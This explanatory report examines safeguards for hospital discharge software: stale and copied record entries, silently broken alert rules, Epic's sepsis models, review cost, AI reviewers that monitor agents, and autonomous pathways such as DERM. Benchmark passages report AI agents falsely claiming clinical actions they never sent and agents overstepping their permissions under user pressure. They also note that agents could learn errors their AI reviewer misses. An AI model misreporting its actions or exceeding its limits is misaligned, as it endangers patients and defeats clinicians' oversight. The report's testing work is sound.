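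Before the Alabama hospital assigned a pharmacist to review late results, 7 of the 36 patients who needed a new prescription had a suitable one within a week of discharge. Afterwards, 19 of 27 did. Readmissions and treatment failures were about equally common in both periods, but too few occurred to show whether the service prevented harm.

Refusing to discharge anyone with a pending result would be a bad rule for software. Among the patients Roy and colleagues studied, it would have kept 1,095 people in hospital for 191 results that might matter, or nearly six patients per result. Many cultures take days, and a patient who waits for one is exposed to the ordinary risks of a hospital stay. Software needs to distinguish a potassium test due back within the hour from a culture that someone can follow up by telephone. Both appear in the record as orders without results, so software can detect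 them, but it becomes dangerous if it checks only the available results and treats a missing one as normal.

### Late entries, copied notes and facts nobody recorded

An entry in the record has both the time the event happened and the time somebody typed it in. A nurse might find at 05:30 that a patient's oxygen has dropped, deal with the patient first, and enter the reading at 07:00. Software that runs at 06:00 would use the previous reading. This delay can also mislead researchers who test a model on old records. If they sort the data by when events happened, the model's 06:00 run includes the 05:30 reading, and they overestimate how well it would do on a live ward.

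Covington and colleagues found that charts in their own service lagged behind the pharmacists' work. Pharmacists often wrote in the record only after speaking to the doctor, the pharmacy and the patient. They reviewed late results for 86 of 98 patients, but only 45 charts contained any note that somebody had seen or acted on the result. Software reading those charts would have missed about half of the work.

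Copied notes give old facts a new date. Doctors often start a daily note by copying yesterday's and then editing it. "On two litres of oxygen" can stay in the notes for days after the oxygen has stopped, which could keep a well patient in hospital. "Lives with husband" can stay there after the husband has died, which could lead to a frail woman being sent home to an empty house. A program that checks the age of each entry wouldn't detect these errors, because the note carries today's date. Medicine lists also go out of date when a patient stops a tablet or another clinic changes the dose. If a list and a note then disagree, the software has to select one, and the more recent entry may be the copied one.

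Some facts never reach the record, as the German discharge planners found when they tried to arrange care at home. These facts can be important. *Beyond the Bedside* (AlMuhaideb, bin Shawyah and colleagues, 2024) cites a French study in which a patient's destination after hospital was one of the main predictors of a long stay.

A blank field for "carer at home" might mean that there is no carer, that there is one, or that nobody asked. Developers have to choose how software treats it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe such a choice in a model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. When the record had no entry for oxygen delivery, the model treated the patient as breathing room air. That is a sensible guess for most hospital patients, but if discharge software did the same for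 a pneumonia patient whose nurse had not yet charted her oxygen, it would miss one of the main reasons to keep her in hospital.

### Rules that silently stop working

Software may stop recognising the right information even when it is in the record. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

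One case involved amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The hospital's software reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for a year without one. In November 2009 somebody changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099 without updating the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients got the new code, but they would not have needed reminders for a year anyway, so the number of reminders looked normal for the first twelve months and then fell slowly. One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration. The team estimated that about 9,800 reminders had gone missing, 29% of the expected total.

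The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires, had stopped in 2009 and restarted in 2011. Old backup tapes showed that somebody, apparently by accident, had added two conditions to the rule, one for the child's sex and one for smoking status. Neither specified a value to match, so the software always treated both as false and the rule could never fire. The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 177,000 reminders. Far fewer children were affected, because the same reminder could appear every time somebody opened a child's chart.

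The other two failures produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders for mammograms and cervical smears. In the other case, a drug database restarted and stopped identifying any drug as an antiplatelet (a drug such as aspirin that prevents clots), so the software recommended antiplatelets for heart patients who were already taking them. Users reported both faults almost at once, though the second took 19 days to fix.

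Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds saw them at least once a year. People who had experienced problems may have been more likely to reply, but a larger analysis, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), found the same patterns across different organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) added nine cases caused by how hospitals code the route by which a patient takes a drug. Covington and colleagues suspect a similar problem in Alabama, where the pharmacists' software missed 12 patients. One likely reason is that the hospital had renamed some of its units and somebody had to update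 the alert by hand.

Failures in discharge software are most dangerous when nobody notices them. Suppose a rule blocks discharge when potassium is above 6, and the laboratory then changes its code for the potassium test. The rule would no longer find any potassium values, so it would never block anyone. Discharges would be slightly faster, which could look like an improvement. Hospitals can catch some of these faults by counting how often each rule fires.

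### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also depend on information that exists only because a clinician has already acted. The best-documented example is a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic Systems, an American company that sells one of the most widely used EHRs. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Kamran and colleagues tested that version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They measured its accuracy three times, each time using predictions from a shorter part of the stay. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used predictions from the whole stay, including those made after sepsis had begun. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

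Doctors often act before a patient meets the sepsis criteria. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a sign of poor circulation. When the team counted only predictions made before any of these orders, the AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model had flagged only one in five of the patients who later developed sepsis. The model used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy came from data showing that a doctor was already treating an infection.

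Another possible explanation is that the record contains less information early on. To test this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple model, so the Epic model's reliance on doctors' behaviour seems to explain some of its drop, but probably not most of it.

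A discharge model that uses orders for take-home medicines will look very accurate, because doctors place those orders after they have decided to send someone home. On a ward where doctors still make every decision, relying on these orders makes the model less useful but does little damage. If the hospital then lets the software decide, doctors may stop placing the orders that the model depends on, and its published accuracy will no longer apply.

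Epic replaced this model in 2022. Version 2 uses a different method, gradient boosting, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than version 1's at every site. When the team counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90, which largely addresses the main criticism of the first version. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, version 2 still produces about three to seven false alarms for every true alert.

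Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop at Mass General Brigham, from an AUROC of 0.89 overall to 0.75 before the first lactate order. A different accuracy measure rose in the same comparison, so the mix of patients may have changed as well.

On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded version 2's scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores were too erratic. This excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Withholding a score is safer than guessing, but the published accuracy doesn't cover these patients.

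In August 2025 Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used version 2.

### When patients or practice change

A model's training data come from particular patients in a particular period. If a hospital starts offering intravenous antibiotics at home, patients can leave two days earlier, but a model trained on older records will keep recommending the later date. If the local home-care agency closes, the same model will recommend discharge too early.

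Developers sometimes leave an unusual period out of a model's training data. AlMuhaideb and colleagues trained a length-of-stay model on data from heart patients in Saudi Arabia from 2019, 2021 and 2022. They excluded 2020 because the pandemic had sharply reduced admissions. This probably makes the model better in an ordinary year, but it was not trained on how the hospital operates in a crisis, when the pressure to free beds is greatest.

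Moving a model to another hospital also changes the patients it is used on. Outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in 2026, covered five Epic models, including some not for sepsis, and found that they performed worse and less consistently in independent studies than in Epic's own figures.

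Training on local data helps, but then the same score means different things at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta to catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

Accuracy doesn't always decline with time. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on patients from the first five months of 2023, tested it between March and August 2024, and detected no loss of accuracy from week to week. Five and a half months is a short period, though, and hospitals need a way to keep monitoring for drift.

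### Language models and changing information

Unlike a conventional model with fixed inputs, a language model can identify why a note such as "daughter moving abroad next week" matters for a discharge. Researchers have tested how well language models perform when information is incomplete or changes partway through.

*Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a Stanford-Harvard research network's review of the main results from 2025. Johri and colleagues found that models performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions, work with incomplete information or revise a decision as new details emerged. McCoy and colleagues tested reasoning under uncertainty and found that models performed closer to medical students than to experienced doctors. The models tended to commit strongly to an answer even when the case was ambiguous. Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in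 multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". The questions still required the same medical reasoning, but the accuracy of some leading models fell by more than a third.

These results fit the headache simulations in which models rarely recognised that they had too little information to decide. Committing early is a particular worry for discharge, where a model may have to abandon a recommendation that was right a few hours ago. But Handler notes that newer systems have superseded many of the models in these studies, and that reasoning models did better in simulated health records, although they sometimes lost context or overlooked critical information. Current models may well handle a changed potassium result correctly if they receive it, but better reasoning would not help if the model last received the record at 06:00 and the result changed afterwards.

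It also matters whether the software takes a patient's earlier condition into account. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of tracking risk in artificial patients on a surgical ward. One used only the current hour's readings, while the other two carried forward some of their earlier concern score. Without memory, the score stayed low and then rose abruptly. Its largest jump averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 and 0.22 for the others. The simpler version with memory often lowered its score after a brief improvement. All three raised the alarm at similar times, so memory mainly gave a human observer more warning that risk was increasing.

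A fixed formula calculated the risk and the language model only wrote the accompanying notes, so this was not a test of how language models reason. The principle still applies to discharge software. A potassium of 5.2 is within the normal range, but if it was 4.4 yesterday and 3.8 the day before, a doctor might want one more test before the patient goes home.

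## Checks between the recommendation and the action

If the software had read the record again just before acting, it could have caught the potassium of 6.9 before the 82-year-old went home. A second reading would not have helped if her blood sample had still been in the laboratory, or if the software had misread the result. Hospitals therefore need several checks that catch different errors.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it stops | How it fails |
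|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | The recommendation reaches a set age | Action on an old reading of the record | The clock starts when the software runs, so a day-old result counts as fresh |
| Rereading the record | The software is about to act | Action after a new result or order has arrived | Late entries and copied notes mislead the second reading as well as the first |
| Hard stop | A required result is pending or a field is empty | Discharge with a known gap in the information | Staff type a placeholder, or a changed test code disables the rule |
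| Pended order | The software prepares an order | Any effect before a clinician signs | The clinician signs without looking, or the order sits unread |
| Second confirmation | The action is high-risk | Slips, such as choosing the wrong patient | The second person trusts the first |
| Cancellable delay | The software schedules an action | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Nobody is watching, for example at night |
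| Abstention | The software is uncertain or lacks information | Guesses | The software is confident and wrong |
| Limits on writing | The software attempts something outside its permissions | Unauthorised orders and changes to the record | A permitted action can still be wrong for the patient |
| Log | The software reads or changes anything | Nothing at the time, but staff can trace an error and find other affected patients | Nobody reads it |
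| Off switch and downtime plan | Staff find a fault, or the record system goes down | Further actions by the software | Actions already in the queue still run |

### Keeping the information current

A hospital can calculate when a recommendation should expire from r, the hourly rate of relevant changes to the patient's record. To keep the chance of such a change before expiry below 1%, the recommendation must expire after about 0.01/r hours. That is one hour for a patient with one relevant change per 100 hours, and 12 minutes for a patient with one every 20 hours. Software can recalculate in seconds, so a short expiry time adds little delay. But if an expired recommendation disappears from the doctor's list, a patient who is well enough to leave may stay in hospital another day.

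Before acting, the software should compare the current record with the information behind its recommendation, and hold the action if anything relevant has changed. The software can also misread an entry even when it finds the right one. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a set of 18,000 chart-reading tasks, gives two examples: an order for a drug does not show that anyone gave it, and a result staff have marked as an error is not a negative result. Software that treats an order as proof that the drug was given could send home a patient who never received her last antibiotic.

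### Reversible and irreversible actions

Pended orders and cancellable delays both let a clinician stop an action, but they have different results if nobody reviews it. A pended order is not carried out, so a patient who is well stays in hospital, whereas an action on a cancellable delay goes ahead. A delay is reasonable for holding a transport slot, because staff can easily release the slot later, but a discharge should normally wait for a signature.

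Most actions are reversible only for a while. The hospital can cancel transport until the ambulance sets off. If software stops a drug, a doctor can restart it but cannot undo the missed doses, which could lead to a stroke in a patient on a blood thinner. The hospital can ask a discharged patient to come back, but by then she may have spent a night at home with nobody measuring her oxygen. When choosing a check, it helps to ask whether staff would usually notice the mistake before it did harm.

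Software can save time without giving up review by preparing for a discharge before a doctor approves it. When a patient looks nearly ready, it could hold a transport slot and request her medicines from the pharmacy, while the discharge order waits for a doctor. If the doctor disagrees, the hospital loses a booking and some of the pharmacist's time. But these preparations also make it harder for the doctor to refuse, because it is awkward to keep a patient whose ambulance has arrived and whose bed has been assigned to someone else.

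### Permissions, logs and the off switch

A hospital could let discharge software read the whole chart, save drafts and hold bookings, but not sign anything. The record system should enforce this limit, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a narrower design in which the software can choose only from a preset list of options. The software records the evidence it had and the probability it assigned to each option, and a clinician then approves, changes or rejects the proposed order. The preset list prevents the software from inventing an order, but the software can still pick the wrong one from the list.

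AI-written notes need limits too, because later readers tend to treat them as fact. One participant interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) warned that putting AI-written patient histories straight into permanent records would cause "terrible mistakes". Other software may also read those notes and repeat an error, and the repetition would then look like independent confirmation. Hospitals can reduce the risk by visibly marking machine-written text as a draft until somebody signs it.

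The log should come from the record system, not from the software's reports of its actions. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that talk to patients, some systems reported clinical actions for which they had sent no matching command. Ward staff who relied on such a message might think a referral had gone to the GP when it had not.

An off switch has to cancel queued actions as well as prevent new ones. Staff also need a way to keep working when the whole record system is down, usually on paper. When the system returns, the record is out of date until staff type up their notes, so discharge software should discard its old recommendations and wait until then to make new ones.

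### What hospitals have tested

Hospitals have tested some of these checks in randomised trials, though on orders that clinicians placed themselves. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a trial of an almost complete hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that dangerously strengthens its effect. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with about 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. A hard stop on discharge could do similar harm, so clinicians need a quick way to override it and give a reason.

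Jason Adelman and colleagues (2013) tested confirmation steps with about 4,000 prescribers in New York. Asking them to confirm the patient's identity with one click reduced wrong-patient orders by 16%. Making them retype the patient's identifiers reduced these orders by 41%, presumably because retyping is harder to do without thinking.

Hospitals routinely use pended orders and paper procedures for downtime. This shows that both are workable, but not how many errors they prevent when AI prepares the orders.

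*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) proposes a system that sends no order or pharmacy message until a clinician approves it in writing. For drugs with a narrow margin between a helpful and a harmful dose, a second clinician must also review the case independently and sign. If each clinician independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the second clinician simply trusts the first signature, they still catch only 60%.

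*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring human intervention for high-risk or irreversible actions and recording who intervened. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes that software prepare low-risk, routine work for clinicians, with deliberate friction at high-risk steps. Both ideas fit the results of the New York trial, but neither paper tests them on patients. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) reviews the wider field and finds mostly technical tests, prototypes and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

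### When review is worth its cost

Review takes up a clinician's time and keeps patients waiting. Suppose the software is wrong with probability p, a reviewer catches a share d of its errors, and each uncaught error does harm H. Without review, the expected harm per case is pH. With review it is p(1 − d)H, plus the reviewer's cost R and the harm from delay D. Review is therefore worth it when:

p·d·H > R + D

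The comparison needs a common unit, and money is convenient, though using it requires putting a price on harm to patients. NHS England's estimate of the cost of delayed discharges works out at about £560 per bed day, so a two-hour wait costs about £47. The other figures below are assumptions.

| | Holding a transport slot | Discharging a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 10% | 5% |
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 60% |
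| Harm per error (H) | £30 | £10,000 |
| **Harm that review prevents (p·d·H)** | **£1.80** | **£300** |
| Reviewer's time (R) | £5 | £10 |
| Harm from delay (D) | £2 | £47 |
| **Cost of review (R + D)** | **£7** | **£57** |

Reviewing the booking is not worthwhile. Even if the software were wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer caught every error, each review would prevent an average of only £6 of harm and cost £7. Reviewing the discharge is clearly worthwhile, and would remain so until the software's error rate fell to about 1% (£57 ÷ (0.6 × £10,000)).

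Whether review is worthwhile for the discharge also depends on how quickly the reviewer comes. If the software recommends discharge at 5 p.m. and nobody looks until 9 a.m., the delay costs about £373, which is more than the £300 that review prevents. Taken literally, the rule would then have the hospital send the patient home without review. But if the hospital could pay £100 for a doctor to review the case within two hours, the total cost would fall to £147 and review would be worthwhile. Hospitals should therefore try to speed up review before they consider removing it.

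The rule leaves out several things. Reviewers sometimes block correct discharges, and wrongly keeping 5% of fit patients for an extra day adds about £27 per case. The detection rate also isn't fixed, because reviewers who are rushed or rarely see errors may catch fewer of them. And an average of £10,000 can combine harmless mistakes with a few deaths. Many people would accept a higher average cost to avoid the deaths, and the patients who bear the risk are often not the ones who benefit from the free bed.

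The rule also treats each case separately. If a laboratory changes a test code, the same error may affect every patient that day, and a reviewer who notices it once can protect all of them. A hospital also learns its software's error rate through review, so if it stops reviewing altogether, it will not know when p has risen. Hospitals often don't know R either. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* lists the cost of case review among the things future studies need to measure.

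### Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

The chance of error differs between patients, so a hospital could have clinicians review only the cases where it is high. Software can help by abstaining, which means making no recommendation and passing the case to a clinician. This works only if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, tested whether AI systems defer when they should, using 750 questions about real patient records. The systems could answer yes or no, or defer by saying that information was missing or that the evidence was medically ambiguous. The best of the 16 systems gave the right answer 76.1% of the time. When a system should have deferred, it gave a firm answer in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases, depending on the system. Deferring when the record settled the question was less common, at 7.3% to 16.5%. The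 researchers work at Scale AI, which has an interest in the subject because it sells AI systems to hospitals, though the results are unfavorable to the technology.

In one case, 16 systems had to decide whether the record established why a patient with liver disease had become confused. She had fluid in her abdomen, and an infection there was the most dangerous possibility, but nobody had taken a sample, so the right answer was that information was missing. Thirteen systems gave a firm answer anyway, and seven ruled out infection on the basis of other tests.

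Asking the same system again did not help much, because it tended to repeat its wrong answers. More reasoning improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The systems' stated confidence was also too imprecise for the discharge example above. Review in that example stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 1%, but even the best system's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average.

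*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems outside medicine. It tested three measures of uncertainty on customer-service tasks in retail and telecoms, using two models that are no longer among the strongest. The measures predicted whether a task would fail or succeed with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing. This is difficult partly because an AI system's uncertainty changes as it asks questions and looks things up.

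For now, it is safer to base abstention on facts that anyone can check, such as a pending potassium test or a record that doesn't list who is at home. A hospital can use the software's low confidence to add cases to the list a clinician sees, but it shouldn't use high confidence to take cases off that list.

### AI agents that work in the record

An AI agent is a language model that can use other software to carry out a task in several steps. In a hospital, it might look up results, place orders and write notes. Companies already sell such agents. Scale AI's *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (2026) describes one that recommends tests and prescriptions and another that drafts clinical reports, with clinicians reviewing the output of both.

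Researchers test agents on copies of record systems, away from real patients. An early test, MedAgentBench, has 300 tasks written by physicians, and the best model in its first round completed about 70%, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. Most of its tasks are short, such as finding a result or placing one order. Its scoring also misses some unsafe behaviour. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 38 correct runs and deleted the laboratory check that should have come before an order, and the benchmark's grader still passed all 38.

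*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer tasks based on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The 100 tasks take an average of 27 steps in the record, and the agent has to pass every checkpoint, from finding the data to writing the note. GPT-5.5 did best of 12 models, completing 46% of tasks on a single attempt. It completed 57% at least once in three attempts but only 28% all three times, so its success varied between attempts on 29% of tasks. A hospital would find that inconsistency hard to manage, because one successful trial run would be weak evidence that the agent would succeed with the next patient.

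A failed task is not always dangerous, since leaving something out of a note is enough to fail. Liu and colleagues report that 43% of the checkpoints GPT-5.5 missed involved clinical reasoning, 28% documentation, 19% carrying out the action and 10% finding the data. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

Part of an agent's performance comes from the software around the model, often called a harness, which supplies information, checks actions and enforces permissions. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) kept each model the same and added a harness designed for healthcare. Success rose in 19 of 24 combinations of agent and test environment. This supports building checks into the workflow, although the study counted a task as successful if any of three attempts worked, while on a ward the first attempt affects the patient.

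Most of these tests send commands directly to the record system. *SimEHR*, from HealthRex, the group behind *PhysicianBench*, instead makes the agent use a realistic screen with a mouse and keyboard. Among other things, the agent must choose correctly between signing an order and leaving it as a draft. An agent that signs an order it should have left as a draft bypasses the clinician's review, so hospitals should make it impossible for agents to sign orders. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) warns that agents can also score well on individual tasks but ignore an update or leave a handover incomplete.

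An agent used as decision support may recommend and draft but must leave the decision to a clinician. The closest test of whether agents respect such limits is *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), though it mostly covers other kinds of work. It put 12 agents through 1,072 simulated scenarios in which another model, playing the user, pressed them to overstep. The agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average, with rates below 10% for two Claude models and above 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. The scenarios were built to provoke mistakes, so these rates do not apply to everyday work.

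In one scenario, an agent was allowed to check building records and prepare recommendations, but not to close a permit while an inspection was outstanding. According to a summary, every inspection had passed. The agent found in the original records that the fire inspection was still pending, but closed the permit anyway under pressure from the user. A discharge agent could fail in the same way if a note read "bloods fine" while the laboratory system still showed a test as pending.

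Agents behaved unsafely in 77.9% of scenarios with misleading information, but did better when the danger was an obviously unauthorised decision. Warning them about their limits reduced unsafe behaviour overall, but helped less with misleading information. An agent without permission to sign a discharge can still draft one from a false summary, so whoever signs needs to see the original results.

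### A second AI as the reviewer

A second AI could review every recommendation within seconds, which would make R and D very small. Its usefulness would depend on how many errors it caught.

Ghafouri tested six freely available models as reviewers of agents' work in MedAgentBench. She took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. A reviewer that flags everything would catch every error but be useless, so she measured how much more often a reviewer flagged the faulty copy than the original.

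When the reviewers saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not pick out the faulty ones. If an error left the answer unchanged, the faulty and correct versions looked identical to them. When they also saw the agent's commands and the record system's replies, they flagged only 7% of the correct runs. For errors that did not change the final answer, they flagged the faulty copy 81 percentage points more often than the original, which implies that they caught about 88% of those errors.

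Showing reviewers the agent's reasoning as well did not help overall, and it made them worse at spotting misreported values, perhaps because a plausible explanation can make a wrong number seem right. MedGemma, a medically trained model, did worse than its general-purpose counterpart and was the only reviewer to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

Suppose software recommends 1,000 discharges, 50 of them unsafe, and a clinician independently catches 60% of the unsafe ones and never blocks a safe one. The table uses these assumptions and the 88% and 7% from this test.

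| Arrangement | Cases the clinician reads | Unsafe discharges that go ahead | Safe discharges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician reviews everything | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| AI reviews everything and blocks what it flags | 0 | 6 | 67 |
| AI flags cases and the clinician decides those | 111 | 24 | 0 |
| Both review everything and either can block | 1,000 | 2 | 67 |

Letting the AI choose which cases the clinician reads saves most of the review work, but in this example it is slightly less safe than having the clinician review every case. Six unsafe discharges go ahead because the AI misses them, and another 18 because the clinician overrules a correct warning. A warning that points to the exact problem would probably help the clinician do better than 60%.

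The table makes the AI look too good in one respect, because Ghafouri's planted errors were visible in the agent's work or in the record, whereas a discharge can be unsafe for a reason nobody wrote down. The two reviewers may also make the same mistakes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that AI reviewers often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but that agreement varied a lot between tasks. They also warn that an AI reviewer can share weaknesses with the model it checks.

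An unsafe discharge that passes an AI review may be more dangerous than one that nobody has checked, because staff who see the approval may check less carefully. The harm can also spread beyond one patient, because developers sometimes use AI reviewers to train clinical agents, and an agent trained this way could learn to make the errors its reviewer cannot detect.

AI reviewers do better with explicit standards. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, had a model compare each step of a diagnosis with written clinical guidelines, and consult more guidelines when it was uncertain. On past records covering three diseases, the model distinguished correct from incorrect diagnoses with an AUROC above 0.94. Without guidelines, its ratings did not reliably separate the two. The criteria to reside would be an obvious standard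 to try for discharge in England.

Simple rules also catch errors that language models miss. When Ghafouri combined the AI reviewers with a rule-based checker that had access to the full record, the combination caught 97% of the planted errors. She had used a similar checker to select the correct runs, so this test can't show how many false alarms the rules would raise on a ward. Even so, a hospital should run such rules first, since a program can check whether a potassium result is pending without judgement.

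## Systems that act without a clinician reviewing each case

Some hospitals and clinics run autonomous pathways, in which the AI's decision takes effect for some patients without a clinician reviewing the case. The established examples all involve outpatients, and each addresses one narrow question, such as whether a mole is harmless. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), from the London company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of skin. Dora, from the British company Ufonia, telephones people after cataract surgery. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes reports on normal chest X-rays. LumineticsCore, which American regulators authorised in 2018, checks the eyes of people with diabetes.

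| | DERM | Dora | ChestLink | LumineticsCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Magnified photographs of a skin lesion | The patient's spoken answers | A chest X-ray | Photographs of the retinas |
| What the software decides | Whether the lesion is benign | Whether any symptom needs a clinician's attention | Whether the X-ray is normal, with high confidence | Whether diabetes has done more than mild damage |
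| What can follow without review | Discharge from the urgent cancer pathway | Discharge from follow-up | A final report of a normal X-ray | Another test in a year |
| Who is excluded | Children, and lesions that are hard to photograph or assess | People with complicated surgery or other serious eye disease | Anyone with a possible abnormality | People under 22 or with known diabetic eye disease |
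| Who can step in | The patient, the GP, or a dermatologist if the hospital adds a second check | The patient and clinic staff | The doctor who requested the X-ray | The patient's primary care clinician |

In all four systems, a clinician becomes involved after a worrying result, but a reassuring result can end the process without one. A false alarm therefore leads to an unnecessary appointment, while a missed disease may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse.

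Some medical devices have acted alone for much longer because no clinician could respond in time. Implanted defibrillators shock a heart in a dangerous rhythm, and automated insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes. DERM and Dora are instead meant to save time for clinicians who could do the work themselves. Utah has gone further, with pilots that let AI renew some prescriptions. American insurers have also used predicted discharge dates to decide when to stop paying for care, which creates pressure to discharge patients but does not order it.

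### How DERM discharges a patient

A GP who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway. A trained nurse, healthcare assistant or photographer then takes pictures with a smartphone and a dermoscopic (magnifying) lens. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes how an algorithm that does not keep learning from new cases then gives a suspected diagnosis. If that diagnosis is benign, the NHS can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway, with advice to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes. A dermatologist reviews the case if the suspected diagnosis is cancer or a precancer.

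Patients should give informed consent first and can refuse. A hospital can also have a dermatologist check the images of everyone DERM would discharge (a "second read"). NHS England advises new sites to consider starting with second reads and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they run the pathway. The number of hospitals with DERM is therefore a poor measure of how many patients are discharged without review.

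Many patients never reach the software. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) list the exclusions at their hospital in Salford. DERM does not assess patients under 18 or those with four or more lesions. It also excludes lesions that are ulcerated, wider than 2.3 cm, previously biopsied, or hidden by hair, tattoos or scars, and those on the palms, soles, genitals or mucous membranes. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, according to company data cited by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use. DERM also could not analyse the photographs of 208 of the 1,230 lesions in the Salford study. Its accuracy figures leave out all of these lesions, some of which are difficult for dermatologists too.

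A patient discharged from the urgent cancer pathway may still need care. DERM can identify only six types of benign lesion and two types of precancer. Someone with an inflammatory skin disease may leave the pathway without a diagnosis and wait for a routine appointment, whereas a dermatologist might have treated the disease at the first visit.

The largest expansion so far began in autumn 2026. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DERM is going live in all 18 NHS trusts in South East England, which will cover another 9 million people for three years. Twenty-five English trusts already used it. In its press release, Skin Analytics says it expects the region to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment, which would free 13,500 consultant hours, or about 27,000 appointments, a year. The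 release also gives the share as up to 40%.

DERM has a Class III CE mark, the European certification for the highest-risk medical devices. Skin Analytics says that Scarlet, a private certifying body, issued it. The company describes DERM as the first and only AI certified for autonomous use in that class. ChestLink is also certified for autonomous use, but in a lower class.

### What a 99.5% rule-out figure means

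Skin Analytics reports that when DERM rules out skin cancer, it is right 99.5% of the time. The figure comes from *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for the company. They analysed 90,236 lesions with known outcomes from December 2023 to November 2025, including 9,643 cancers. A dermatologist also looked at every lesion, so missed cancers were less likely to go unnoticed.

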